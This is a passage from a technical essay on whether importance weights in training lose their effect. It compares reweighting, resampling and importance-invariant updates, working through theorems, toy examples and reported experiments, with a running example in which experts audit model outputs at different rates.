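Squared loss, the square of the difference between a prediction and its target, behaves differently. It reaches zero at a finite setting of the parameters, so margins don't grow forever and the head-start argument doesn't apply. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, showed that weights lose their effect anyway. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training without weights.)

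A linear model with three parameters, fitted to two audited outputs, illustrates their argument. The first output has features (1, 0, 1) and a target of 1, and the second has features (0, 1, 1) and a target of 0. The model predicts by multiplying each feature by the matching parameter and adding the results. The parameters (1, 0, 0) fit both targets, but so do (1 − s, −s, s) for any number s. These solutions give different predictions for new outputs. For an output with features (0, 0, 1), the prediction is s.

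Now consider what a training step can do. The gradient of the squared loss on an example is a multiple of that example's features, and a weight only changes the multiple. So each step adds some amount of (1, 0, 1) and some amount of (0, 1, 1) to the parameters, and nothing else. If training starts from zero, the parameters always have the form

c₁ · (1, 0, 1) + c₂ · (0, 1, 1) = (c₁, c₂, c₁ + c₂).

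Fitting the two targets requires 2c₁ + c₂ = 1 and c₁ + 2c₂ = 0. The only solution is c₁ = 2/3 and c₂ = −1/3, so the parameters must end at (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), which is the case s = 1/3. A weight of 20 on the first output makes the model fit it sooner, but training continues until the error on the second output is also gone, so the parameters still end at the same point.

Zhai and colleagues prove this for any number of examples, as long as no example's features are a combination of the others'. Their Theorem 1 applies whenever the training error goes to zero, even if the weights change during training, as they do in methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The theorem also covers drawing examples at random, since leaving an example out of a step is the same as giving it a weight of zero for that step (which matters for replay, discussed later).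 Theorem 2 shows that the training error does go to zero if the step size is small enough and each weight settles at some positive value.

They checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Training without weights, with fixed importance weights and with weights that adapted to each group's loss all led to the same parameters. The test is tiny, but the theorem doesn't need much empirical support, and the test mainly confirms that convergence happens within a practical number of steps. Under squared loss with suitable step sizes, errors shrink by a roughly constant factor per step, so the effect of the weights disappears far faster than 1/ln t.

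The weights still affect the path that training takes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis calculated the size of this effect in a simplified network with squared loss, two common classes and two rare ones. When each common class has ten times as many examples as each rare one, the unweighted model learns to tell the common classes apart at time 0.32 and the rare ones at time 1, in the model's own units. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size bring both times to 0.30, and training ends at the same solution either way. In their experiment with real digits, the unweighted network took 4.6 times as long to learn the second distinction as the first. The simplified model, which ignores the images, predicts a ratio of about 3.2, which is reasonably close.

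### From linear models to very wide networks

The parameters of a network usually interact, so a training step isn't just a sum of input features. But in a sufficiently wide network, each parameter moves very little during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. In this model, an input's "features" are the slopes of the network's output with respect to each parameter at the start of training. The argument about combinations of features applies to these slopes instead.

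Zhai and colleagues use this approximation in their Theorem 4 to compare a weighted and an unweighted network that start from the same parameters. They show that after long training, the difference between the networks' predictions for any new input of bounded size shrinks to zero as the networks get wider, at least as fast as width^(−1/4). The result holds with high probability over the random starting parameters.

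The network is assumed to be fully connected, which excludes convolutional networks and the transformers behind language models. Its activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit) must be smooth, which excludes the popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The step size must be small, the weights must settle at positive values, and the starting slopes for different training examples must be linearly independent. In the last layer, every parameter except the intercept must start at zero. Zhai and colleagues added this last condition to fix a flaw they found in an earlier proof of the linear approximation.

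The theorem also requires squared loss, and it can't be extended to logistic loss without a penalty on large parameters. Under logistic loss the parameters grow without limit, so they eventually move far from their starting point and the linear approximation breaks down. For linear models with logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues show that if the training error goes to zero and the direction of the parameters converges, the limit is the max-margin solution. This holds even if the weights keep changing, provided none shrinks to zero.

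### Ordinary networks with exponential-type loss

A different body of theory describes networks as their parameters grow in magnitude. It began with homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A ReLU network without intercepts is an example. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the results to networks that are only approximately homogeneous, including residual networks like the one Byrd and Lipton tested. Once the training loss is low enough, the parameters grow without limit and their direction converges.

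Cai and colleagues consider only unweighted loss, but the identity at the start of this section lets us apply their theorem to fixed weights. A weighted exponential loss is the same as an unweighted one for a network whose margin on each example is smaller by the constant ln w. Their conditions allow such constant offsets, which become negligible compared with the output as the parameters grow. The weights therefore do not affect the margin problem that describes the limit. However, the theorem also requires the loss to be low enough first, and a large weight makes that requirement stricter.

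The guarantee is weaker for deep networks than for linear classifiers, whose max-margin solution is unique. For deep networks, Cai and colleagues prove only that the limit satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are necessary for a maximum margin but not sufficient. A network may have many solutions that satisfy them, and the theorem doesn't rule out that the weights influence which one it reaches. Proposition 3 of Xu and colleagues avoids this problem for networks, but it describes the best solution under a penalty that shrinks to zero, which training might not find.

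In *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, Wang (2026) gets closer to the true maximum for networks with one hidden layer. The network learns which of two medical treatments suits which patient, using weights similar to audit weights. Each patient's weight is their outcome divided by the probability of receiving the treatment they got. A patient who got an unlikely treatment therefore counts for more, just as a rarely audited output does.

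Wang proves that if the network is infinitely wide, its starting parameters cover every direction and training converges, then the limit is a true solution of the max-margin problem. Positive weights leave that problem and its best value unchanged. The central step is again to show that the head start from the weights fades. If β is the overall scale of the parameters, wᵢ is example i's weight and uᵢ is its margin after dividing by that scale, the weighted loss behaves like the smallest of the numbers uᵢ − (ln wᵢ)/β, and the second term vanishes as β grows. But Wang notes that if several networks share the largest possible margin, the weights may still affect which one training reaches.

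The weights may therefore have a lasting effect, but its size is unknown. Two networks with the same smallest margin on the 1,400 audits could disagree about many outputs that no expert has checked, and nothing in the theorem suggests that the weights would favour the network that is better on routine outputs. A possible effect of this kind is much weaker than the correction that a weight of 1/p is supposed to provide. The methods that Wang recommends in practice also include a penalty on the parameters, so they don't rely on this limit.

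Other optimizers have different limits. Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove in *Watch Your Step* that, in networks with more than two layers, Adam with a constant step size tends towards a kind of margin that depends on the course of training. This could give example weights another way to have a lasting effect on the trained network.

### How far the theorems reach

Taken literally, the logarithmic rate is too slow to explain the experiments. In the two-point example with weights of 256:1, the boundary comes within 0.05 of the midpoint only when the slope reaches about 55, which would take more than 10²⁴ steps at a step size of 0.01. Yet Byrd and Lipton's networks stopped showing a clear effect of the weights within 1,000 epochs. Hill and colleagues also doubted that networks get anywhere near the max-margin solution in an ordinary training run.

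A plausible explanation is that the weights' effect becomes too small to measure long before it disappears. A shift in the score changes a predicted label only if the score was close to zero. In the two-point example, weights of 256:1 shift scores by about 2.8. If a network gives most test images scores of plus or minus 20 after hundreds of epochs, including many that it misclassifies, few scores lie within 2.8 of zero. Counting the test images in that range at different epochs would be an easy test of this conjecture.

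The theory fits some of the other experimental findings. It predicts that weights matter early in training, when margins are small. It also explains why they can still matter just after a network reaches perfect training accuracy, which only requires margins above zero. The theory is consistent with the fading that Byrd and Lipton saw in their residual network after they removed batch normalization, but it doesn't explain why the effect lasted with batch normalization.

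The wide-network theorem has the most doubtful assumptions. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that networks whose parameters barely move may not be representative of real ones, which learn new features as they train. I would not use a theorem about infinitely wide, fully connected networks to predict how a language model behaves after a few hours of fine-tuning.

A more practical limitation for audits is that all of these theorems describe training that goes on indefinitely, while fine-tuning on expert verdicts might last three or four epochs. If the model gives the correct verdicts a probability of about 99% by then, a head start of 2.3 is still half of a typical margin, and the weights still have much of their intended effect.

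The proofs also indicate what could change the outcome when training runs long. Under squared loss, the endpoint depends on the training examples and the starting parameters, so Zhai and colleagues suggest gathering more data or starting from a better pretrained model. They also suggest different loss functions and show that a penalty on large parameters makes little difference unless it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data, which a later section discusses. In the audit example, gathering more data would mean collecting more verdicts on routine outputs, since a new verdict can still move the boundary after long training, when a larger weight on an old one no longer can.

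## The case for resampling: less noise in each training step

Most of the proofs that the effect of weights fades assume small training steps, and several assume that each step uses the whole training set. Under those conditions, reweighting and resampling follow nearly the same path because their expected gradients are identical. In practice, each step is fairly large and uses only a few examples. An and colleagues argue that resampling works better in this setting because its steps vary less around the same average.

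### Same average, different variance

Take a population with two groups. Let a be a group's true share of the population and f its share of the training sample, so that the group's importance weight is a/f. Write G for the average squared length of the group's gradients and ḡ for the expected gradient. If each step uses one example, the variance of the gradient is

reweighting: (a₁²/f₁) · G₁ + (a₂²/f₂) · G₂ − |ḡ|²

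resampling: a₁ · G₁ + a₂ · G₂ − |ḡ|².

Variance depends on the square of each step's size. Under reweighting, a group that appears in a fraction f of the steps has those steps scaled by a/f, so it contributes f · (a/f)² = a²/f. Under resampling, it appears unscaled in a fraction a of the steps and contributes a. An under-represented group has f smaller than a, so a²/f is larger than a. Reweighting is noisier here because it takes rare large steps instead of frequent small ones, even though they add up to the same total.

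In the audit example, routine outputs have a true share of 0.8 and a sample share of 0.286, so their factor a²/f is 2.24, compared with 0.056 for high-risk outputs. If gradients in both groups have the same typical size, the factors add up to about 2.3 under reweighting and exactly 1 under resampling. Reweighting would then need batches of roughly 73 audits to make its training steps as steady as those of resampling with batches of 32.

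*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* independently reaches a similar result, after adjusting the step sizes so that both methods take the same average step. If the weight w on rare classes offsets their rarity and all gradients have similar lengths, the average squared update under reweighting is around w times that under oversampling. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. For two classes with a 100:1 imbalance, where w is 100, the formulas above give a factor of about 25. In Li and colleagues' translation experiments, the variance of the gradient's length between batches was 2.25 with reweighting and 0.62 with resampling.

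### A step that overshoots

An and colleagues show with a small example that this noise can change which solution training reaches. The model has a single parameter θ, and its loss has two valleys, at −1 and +1. The first group's loss is flat except around −1, and the second group's is flat except around +1. The groups make up 0.4 and 0.6 of the population, so the valley at +1 is deeper and the correct answer. But they make up 0.9 and 0.1 of the sample, and the step size is 0.5.

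Reweighting multiplies the second group's gradient by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Near +1, that group's gradient equals the distance from the bottom of the valley, so a step on one of its examples covers 0.5 × 6 = 3 times that distance. The step lands twice as far away on the other side, which quadruples the squared error. This happens in 10% of the steps and the other 90% change nothing, so each step multiplies the squared error by 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.30 on average.

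The stability condition splits this number into a part from the average step and a part from the noise. With step size η, the squared error is multiplied on average by

reweighting: (1 − ηa)² + η² · a² · (1 − f)/f = 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.30

resampling: (1 − ηa)² + η² · a · (1 − a) = 0.49 + 0.06 = 0.55.

Reweighting and resampling take the same average step, so the first terms are equal. The total is above 1 for reweighting, so small errors grow and training can't stay at the correct minimum. With resampling, these errors shrink by almost half per step.

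At the wrong minimum, the first group's weight is only 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and the multiplier under reweighting is about 0.64, so reweighting is stable there. Under reweighting, θ eventually overshoots from the correct valley into the wrong one. It can't return, because the second group's gradient is zero there and the first group's examples pull θ towards −1.

Resampling is also stable at the wrong minimum, where its multiplier is 0.70. If training starts in the valley around that minimum, neither method moves it out. Resampling helps training stay at a correct solution that reweighting would lose, but it doesn't particularly help training find one.

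At +1, every example's gradient is zero, because the first group's loss is flat there and the second group's is at its minimum. The same is true of a network that fits every training target. There is no noise exactly at the solution, so the important question is whether a small disturbance dies out or grows. Proofs that assume small enough steps do not address this question, because the disturbance then dies out under either method.

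*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more general test for overparameterized models, based on the Lyapunov exponent, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which a step multiplies a small error. For typical solutions that fit all the data, SGD is locally stable if the exponent is negative and unstable if it is positive. In An and colleagues' example, the exponent at the correct minimum is 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.07 for reweighting and 0.6 × ln 0.5 = −0.42 for resampling, so this test gives the same result as the one based on squared error.

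The toy example differs from a large network because its wrong valley fits the second group badly, whereas an overparameterized network has many solutions that fit all the training data. Training then tends to settle where it is stable, at solutions where the loss is not too sharply curved around heavily weighted examples. The toy example doesn't show whether these solutions do better or worse on new data.

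Second, the curvature of the logistic loss falls as a model becomes confident. The curvature with respect to the model's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.01 at 99% and about 0.0001 at 99.99%. A weight that makes a step overshoot early in training may therefore be harmless later. The curvature of squared loss stays the same however well the model fits, so the instability is a more persistent problem when a network predicts numbers.

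### The small-step version

An and colleagues also analyze the case of small steps by treating SGD as a stochastic differential equation, which combines a steady drift downhill with continuous random jitter. Over a very long run, such a process spends most of its time in valleys that are deep compared with the noise inside them.

Two V-shaped valleys with the same shares as before illustrate this. The slopes of a V don't flatten towards the bottom, so the noise never disappears. If each group's slope is 1 in its own valley and 0 in the other, resampling gives a noise variance of 0.24 in both valleys, and the process favours the deeper, correct one. Reweighting gives a variance of 3.24 in the correct valley and 0.018 in the wrong one, so the process easily leaves the correct valley but almost never leaves the wrong one.

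The proofs cover only simple loss shapes like these, not networks with millions of parameters. The result also describes the long run, and the time needed to cross between valleys grows exponentially as the steps shrink, so a training run of normal length with small steps might stay in the valley where it started. In a network that fits every training example, the noise vanishes at the solution, so the V-shaped example is a poor model of the end of training. The overshooting example is more relevant to overparameterized networks.

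### Bank customers and house prices

An and colleagues compared the methods on two standard prediction tasks. The first was to classify customers in a bank's marketing data. They trained for 5 epochs and measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Resampling reached 0.952, reweighting 0.931 and the baseline 0.928, so reweighting improved very little on the baseline.

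The second task was to predict house prices, with 400 epochs of training and 10 runs. The mean squared error was about 80,000 with resampling and between 90,000 and 94,000 with reweighting. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 283 and 300 to 307, a difference of 6% to 8%. (A third experiment, on off-policy reinforcement learning, also favoured resampling.)

These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. An and colleagues don't report tuning the step size separately for each method. A step size that suits resampling may be too large for reweighting, in which case the comparison mostly measures the effect of a poorly chosen step size. They also trained with Adam, so the stability limits for plain SGD don't directly apply. Their 5 epochs of training are too few to show what happens after a network has fitted all its data.

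### Smaller steps, larger batches

In the overshooting example, a smaller step does fix the problem. The condition for reweighting simplifies to η · a/f < 2, so any step size below 1/3 is stable at the correct minimum. For resampling the limit is 2, six times higher, because the largest weight is 6. An and colleagues' own simulations agree that the gap closes: in their toy examples it disappeared at step sizes below 0.4 in one case and 0.12 in the other. (A simulation can look stable slightly above the exact limit, since errors grow slowly there.)

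Larger batches also help. Averaging B independent draws per step divides the noise term by B, so the multiplier for reweighting becomes 0.49 + 0.81/B. With a batch of two, it is about 0.90, which is stable. The failure in the example therefore depends on a batch size of one, which few people use with large networks.

*Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) supports this more generally, for solutions that fit all the data. It proves that reducing the batch size never raises the largest stable step size. With batch size B, the limit is the same as for a procedure that takes each step on a single example with probability roughly 1/B, and on the whole training set otherwise. Once the batch is large enough, the limit is close to that of full gradient descent, where reweighting and resampling are the same algorithm.

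Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can make training unstable at a step size that looks safe. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that when noise dominates, as in small batches, SGD with step size η and momentum β is about as stable as plain SGD with a step size of η/(1 − β), which is ten times larger at the common setting of β = 0.9. With large batches, however, the same momentum nearly doubles the curvature that training can tolerate. Importance weights add noise, so a step size and momentum tuned without them may no longer be stable once they are added.

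Reweighting can also look worse than it is if the audit weights are not divided by their average, because steps under plain SGD then become about seven times larger. With the division, the weights lower the stability limit by a factor of at most 2.8.

### Comparisons that tuned the step size

The best available test of the tuning question is in *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction* (2019), which predates An and colleagues' paper. Schlegel, Chung and colleagues trained models to predict the results of one way of acting from data gathered under another, and varied the step size for each method. In a grid of four rooms, with 25 runs, resampling learned faster than the weighting methods and worked over a wider range of step sizes. On a simple chain of states, with 100 runs, resampling was the least sensitive to step size.

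They also trained a convolutional network on images from a car-racing simulator, where weights could reach about 1,000. Resampling again performed best over the range of step sizes they tried, so one badly chosen step size doesn't explain its advantage on its own. But these weights are far more extreme than the audit weights of 2.8 and 0.28. In a version of the four rooms with continuous positions, the gap between resampling and reweighting narrowed in some settings because the model could learn about a rarely visited place from nearby ones.

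Schlegel and colleagues measured the variance of the updates at different stages of training on the chain. Early on, it was much lower with resampling than with reweighting, but it was close to zero for both once the predictions had largely converged. Lower noise therefore helps a model learn quickly, but it doesn't clearly explain why resampling would still have an effect once the model fits its data.

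Resampling's advantage also grows with the imbalance, as expected from the factor a²/f. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) compares the methods on coloured images of digits, where each digit usually has its own colour and a small minority of images break the pattern. When the minority made up 0.5% of the data, resampling reached 96.9% accuracy and reweighting 94.7%. At 1% the figures were 97.4% and 97.2%, and at 5% they were 98.6% and 98.5%. Routine outputs make up 29% of the audits, so on this evidence the choice of method would make little difference to accuracy.

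### When reweighting is less noisy

Resampling does not always have the lower variance. Subtracting one formula from the other for the audit example gives

1.44 · G(routine) − 0.144 · G(high-risk).

Reweighting is noisier than resampling if this is positive. It is less noisy if the squared gradients of the high-risk audits are more than ten times as large as those of the routine ones, meaning the gradients are more than about 3.2 times as long. Li and colleagues state a theorem that reweighting always has at least as much variance as resampling, but this can hold only if gradient sizes are restricted in some way, and the quantity they plot treats the sizes as equal.

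Such a difference in gradients is quite possible in an audit. Under logistic loss, the slope with respect to the score is 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct label. If that probability is 99% on routine outputs and 70% on high-risk ones, the slopes are 0.01 and 0.3. Experts often check outputs at a high rate because the model is likely to be wrong about them, and those outputs have large gradients.

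The two theorems on variance by Schlegel and colleagues have conditions of this kind. One assumes that examples with large weights also have large enough updates, and that examples with small weights don't have very large ones. The other assumes that the size of an update is unrelated to its weight. Schlegel and colleagues expect this second condition to hold early in training, when the model is wrong more or less at random, and to fail later as the model becomes accurate in some places before others.

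Reweighting and resampling are two options among many. If training draws a group a fraction q of the time and multiplies its gradient by a/q, the expected gradient is the same for any positive q. Reweighting sets q to f, and resampling sets it to a. The variance is lowest when q is proportional to a · √G, the group's true share times the typical length of its gradient. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) applies this principle to individual examples, drawing those with large gradients more often and rescaling the gradients to compensate. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) restates the same optimum.

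In the audit example, if high-risk gradients were ten times as long as routine ones, the best q would equal the sample shares of 29% and 71%, and plain reweighting would be optimal. Resampling would be optimal if the lengths were equal. Someone choosing between the two methods could record the gradient lengths in each group for a few hundred steps and see which case is closer.

Later work has moved towards combining the two. *Combining resampling and reweighting for faithful stochastic optimization* (2021) finds that a combined scheme is stable over a wider range of step sizes than SGD with uniform sampling, particularly when curvature differs greatly between directions. Recomputing the weights and sampling rates at every step takes a lot of computation, so practical versions approximate them. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025), a study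 of linear regression, concludes that sampling rates and loss weights play complementary roles. They can reduce both the noise in the gradient and the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

The strongest recent evidence against a general preference for resampling comes from language-model pretraining. *Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens of general knowledge and mathematics. With a 7:1 mix and equal weights, a model scored 31.40 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 27.67 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Doubling the weight on mathematics on the same data raised the scores to 32.27 and 38.59. Changing the mix to 3:1 or 1:1 instead gave a generally worse trade-off between the two tests, although the 1:1 mix remained competitive when mathematics was the main priority.

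These runs shared one learning-rate schedule, so the other mixes might have done better with separately tuned schedules. Li, Zhang and colleagues study this question in a simpler model, linear regression on two kinds of data that don't interfere with each other. They hold the mix fixed and choose the best step size for each kind of data separately, which amounts to weighting. They prove that no other mix can match the result on both kinds, even with its own best shared step size. A different mix gives one kind of data fewer examples per batch, which makes its gradient noisier, and no step size fully makes up for that.

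This doesn't contradict An and colleagues' variance formulas, which compare ways of giving each group a fixed weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues can choose whatever weights give the best scores, and changing their mix also changes how much data of each kind the model trains on. With 1,400 audits and several epochs, a model could train on every audit under either method, so changing the mix would do less harm.

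Neither method removes the uncertainty from which outputs the experts happened to audit. Schlegel and colleagues split the total variance into noise from drawing stored examples and noise from collecting them, and the second part is the same for reweighting and unbiased resampling. They also define the effective sample size as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,400 audits, this is about 610 under either method.

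## The case for repeated small steps over one large step

In An and colleagues' two-valley illustration, a weight of 6 makes a training step jump over the correct minimum. Drawing the weighted training example more often avoids the jump, but another option is to keep the weight and change how the step uses it. *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* (Karampatziakis and Langford, 2010) shows how to do this for linear models that see each example only once.

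The case for repeated small steps rests on the principle that an example with importance weight h should have the same effect as h ordinary copies of it. This holds for the total loss, where multiplying an example's loss by h is the same as counting it h times. But multiplying the gradient by h, the usual way to apply a weight, breaks the principle. If an example appeared twice, training would take one step, compute a new gradient at the new parameters and take another step. The new gradient would usually be smaller, because the first step had already reduced the error. Doubling the gradient uses the old gradient for both steps.

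Karampatziakis and Langford considered two simpler ways to respect the weights. The first, replay, makes many passes through the data and uses only the examples with larger weights in the later passes. They call this valid but very inefficient. The second is a form of undersampling that keeps each example with a probability proportional to its weight. They say this usually makes the model worse because it throws examples away.

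### One step with a weight of 10

Suppose a linear model predicts a number and is trained with squared loss ½(prediction − target)². Let x be the feature vector of a training example, η the step size, and c = η‖x‖². An ordinary gradient step on the example moves the prediction towards the target by a fraction c of the error, leaving a fraction 1 − c.

Suppose c is 0.2 and the example has a weight of 10. Multiplying the gradient by 10 leaves

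1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1

times the original error. If the prediction was 3 too low, it is now 3 too high. The loss hasn't changed at all, although the model has just taken a very large step that may have damaged its predictions for other examples.

Ten ordinary steps in a row leave

(1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

of the error. Each step removes a fifth of what remains, so the steps shrink as the prediction approaches the target.

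A single step on one example overshoots because the gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the starting point, and the step goes far beyond the region where that slope is accurate. This explanation involves no randomness, unlike An and colleagues' argument about gradient noise.

The same thing can happen with audit weights. At c = 0.2, a routine audit with a weight of 20 would leave −3 times its error, while a high-risk audit with a weight of 2 would leave 0.6 times its error. Dividing the weights by their average gives 2.8 and 0.28, which leave 0.44 and 0.94 times the error, so neither overshoots. But a learner that receives examples one at a time may not know the average weight in advance, and in some applications a few weights are so much larger than the rest that they can still cause overshoot after the division.

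### From ten steps to infinitely many

Ten ordinary steps are safe only if each step is safe. If c were 2.5, each step would overshoot and multiply the error by −1.5, so after ten steps the error would be about 58 times its starting size. Repetition alone also can't implement a weight of 2.8, because the number of steps must be whole.

Karampatziakis and Langford solve both problems by making the steps smaller and more numerous. They replace each ordinary step by n steps with step size η/n. An example with weight h then gets n · h steps, which leave (1 − c/n)^(n·h) of the error. For h = 10 and c = 0.2, this is 0.107 when n is 1 and 0.133 when n is 10. As n grows without limit, it approaches

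exp(−h · c) = exp(−2) ≈ 0.135.

The computer doesn't have to take these steps, because the limit has a formula. Writing θ for the parameters and y for the target, the update is

θ(new) = θ − [(θ · x − y) / (x · x)] · [1 − exp(−h · η · x · x)] · x.

The first bracket is the amount that would remove the whole error, and the second is the fraction of the error to remove. That fraction never exceeds 1, however large the weight. The formula works for any positive weight, including fractional ones, and adds almost no computation.

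The method extends to other losses because, in a linear model, every gradient on the same example points along x. Repeating the example changes only how far the parameters move in that direction. If s(h) is the distance moved after applying a weight of h, then

s′(h) = η · (slope of the loss at the prediction reached so far), with s(0) = 0.

This differential equation describes continuous gradient descent on the loss for a length of time equal to the weight h. Karampatziakis and Langford found formulas for its solution for all the common losses. The hinge loss is zero once an example's margin reaches 1, so the update stops moving the prediction at that point.

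Under logistic loss, the gradual update increases m + exp(m) by h · c, where m is the example's margin. If the margin starts at 0 and h · c = 2, the gradual update raises it to 0.79, while the scaled gradient raises it to 1.0. The difference is mild because there is no target to overshoot, but it becomes large for extreme weights. With a weight of 1,000 and c = 0.2, the scaled gradient gives a margin of 100, and the gradual update gives 5.3. The gradual update adds roughly the logarithm of the weight, as in the earlier two-point example.

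### Two useful properties

Karampatziakis and Langford call their update importance invariant because applying a weight of a and then a weight of b has the same effect as applying a + b at once. For squared loss, this follows from exp(−a · c) · exp(−b · c) = exp(−(a + b) · c). Scaled gradients lack this property, so their result depends on whether a weight is stored as one record or two. With c = 0.2, a weight of 5 multiplies the error by 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0, and a second weight of 5 then changes nothing. A single weight of 10 multiplies the error by 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1, which leaves it as large as it was originally.

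The update is also safe, meaning that it never moves a prediction past its target. This holds at any step size for squared loss and hinge loss. Safety applies only to the example in the current step, so a large update can still make predictions for other examples much worse.

An older method, the implicit update, is also safe but not invariant. It chooses new parameters that minimize

½ · (squared distance from the old parameters) + h · η · (loss on the example).

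The distance term stops the parameters from moving further once the added penalty would exceed the reduction in loss. For squared loss, the implicit update leaves 1/(1 + h · c) of the error, which is one third in the running example. For hinge loss, the implicit and invariant updates are identical. For logistic loss, however, the implicit update has no formula, and finding it numerically takes perhaps ten times as much computation as the invariant update.

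| Method (c = 0.2) | Error left after one update with weight 10 | Error left after two updates with weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled gradient | −100% | 0% |
| Ordinary steps, repeated | 11% | 11% |
| Invariant update | 14% | 14% |
| Implicit update | 33% | 25% |

### Paying for fewer labels

The experiments by Karampatziakis and Langford are unusually close to the audit problem. They used active learning with the same kind of weights as Beygelzimer and colleagues. If the learner requests a text's label with probability P, the labelled text gets a weight of 1/P. The slides *active learning* describe the failure these weights are meant to prevent. A learner that always requests labels near its current boundary, without correcting for this, ends with an error rate of 5% even with unlimited labels, when 2.5% is achievable.

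In the experiments, P depends on how easily the model's prediction for a text could be changed. The algorithm calculates how large an importance weight the text would need for one update to flip the prediction, if the true label were the opposite of the predicted one. If a small weight would be enough, the prediction is uncertain and the text is more likely to get a label.

Karampatziakis and Langford tested this on four text classification datasets, including one of news articles and one of spam emails. They trained a linear model with squared loss, going through each dataset once. For each method, they tried 198 step-size schedules and ten settings for how readily the algorithm requests labels, then compared the runs with the best trade-offs between test error and number of labels.

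With invariant or implicit updates, active learning saved labels on every dataset. Ordinary training on a fully labelled stream needed between 1.82 and 7.56 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy. With scaled gradients, the ratios were 0.45, 0.54, 1.28 and 1.59, so on two datasets active learning needed about twice as many labels as ordinary training. The method for choosing labels was the same throughout, and only the treatment of the weights changed.

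The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weights on training, because the update rule also affects the estimate of how easily a prediction would flip. A better rule may therefore improve both the choice of texts and what the model learns from them. Karampatziakis and Langford also didn't test a learner that trained on each text 1/P times. Their results are strong evidence against scaled gradients in this setting, but only indirect evidence for replay.

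Scaled gradients also work particularly badly in this setting. In this algorithm P is proportional to the step size, so the weights grow as the step size shrinks, and the product of weight and step size stays roughly constant. Overshooting therefore persists, even though the normal shrinking of step sizes during training should make it disappear. An audit with fixed rates of 5% and 50% avoids this problem because its largest weight is always 20, so a smaller step size makes every weighted step smaller.

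In a further experiment, Karampatziakis and Langford gave every example a weight of 1 and compared the update rules on the same four datasets with four losses. After the search over schedules, ordinary gradient descent was slightly more accurate than the invariant update in 11 of the 16 comparisons, but the invariant update worked with many more schedules. Under squared loss, 31% of the schedules came within 0.1 percentage points of the best accuracy with the invariant update, compared with 3% for ordinary gradient descent. Under logistic loss, where there is no target to overshoot, the figures were 11% and 5%. This suggests that gradual steps mainly save people from having to find a good step size, at least when the weights are equal.

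### Why an average of gradients works better

The 2010 paper had little theory to explain these results. It proved only that the invariant update does about as well as gradient descent in the worst case, for unweighted examples with squared loss and features of equal length. *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (Chen and Orabona, 2023) gave a stronger guarantee and explained how the invariant and implicit updates are related.

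All three update rules step along a gradient of the weighted loss, but they differ in where they measure it. A scaled step uses the gradient at the starting point. An implicit (or proximal) step uses the gradient at the point where the step ends. An invariant step uses the average gradient along the way. In the example with a weight of 10, the implicit step's gradient is 33% of the initial gradient, and the invariant step's is 43%. Multiplying these percentages by h · c = 2 gives the share of the error each step removes, which is 67% for the implicit step and 86% for the invariant step, compared with 200% for the scaled step.

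Chen and Orabona measure performance by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed parameters chosen in hindsight. They prove that the upper bound on regret for invariant updates is at least as good as the one for gradient descent, and that every step on which the average gradient scores better by their criterion lowers the bound further. The proof requires the loss to be convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl) and its first and third derivatives to have the same sign, or one of them to be zero, along the path of the update. Squared and exponential loss meet these conditions. Chen and Orabona also list logistic loss, but its third derivative changes sign at a margin of zero, so the proof covers it only for examples that the model already classifies correctly.

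A better upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss on any particular dataset, so Chen and Orabona also tested linear models on standard datasets, with initial step sizes from 0.001 to 1,000 and ten random orderings of the data. Ordinary gradient updates were very sensitive to the step size on the regression tasks, while the invariant and implicit updates worked over a much wider range. They add that the default optimizer in Vowpal Wabbit, a library for training on very large datasets, has used invariant updates for years.

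### What should a weight of 20 do?

These results depend on treating a weight of h as h copies of an example, and there is a good objection to doing this at each step. When an expert audits one routine output in twenty, the other nineteen differ from it, and a model trained on all twenty would get twenty different gradients. By contrast, twenty copies of a single verdict teach the model less and less as it fits that verdict.

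The difference affects the correction for audit rates. Take c = 0.2 again and consider the average effect of an output on its own error, counting the cases where nobody audits it as zero. With scaled gradients, this is p × (1/p) × 0.2, or 20% of the error, at any audit rate. The rates cancel, as they do in the Horvitz–Thompson proof. With invariant updates, it is

p · (1 − exp(−0.2/p)),

which is 4.9% for routine outputs and 16.5% for high-risk ones. The average step therefore still favours the high-risk outputs, by more than three to one. The invariant update has partly undone the correction that the weights were for, because a single example can't remove more than all of its own error.

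One way to apply a weight of h is to multiply the example's update by h, which gives the right average direction but may make the steps unstable. Another is to make the update that h presentations of the example would produce, which keeps the steps stable but makes their average direction somewhat wrong. The weighted loss determines the goal of training but not the steps towards it, so it is compatible with either method. The same choice arises when 1/p multiplies a reward, which a later section covers.

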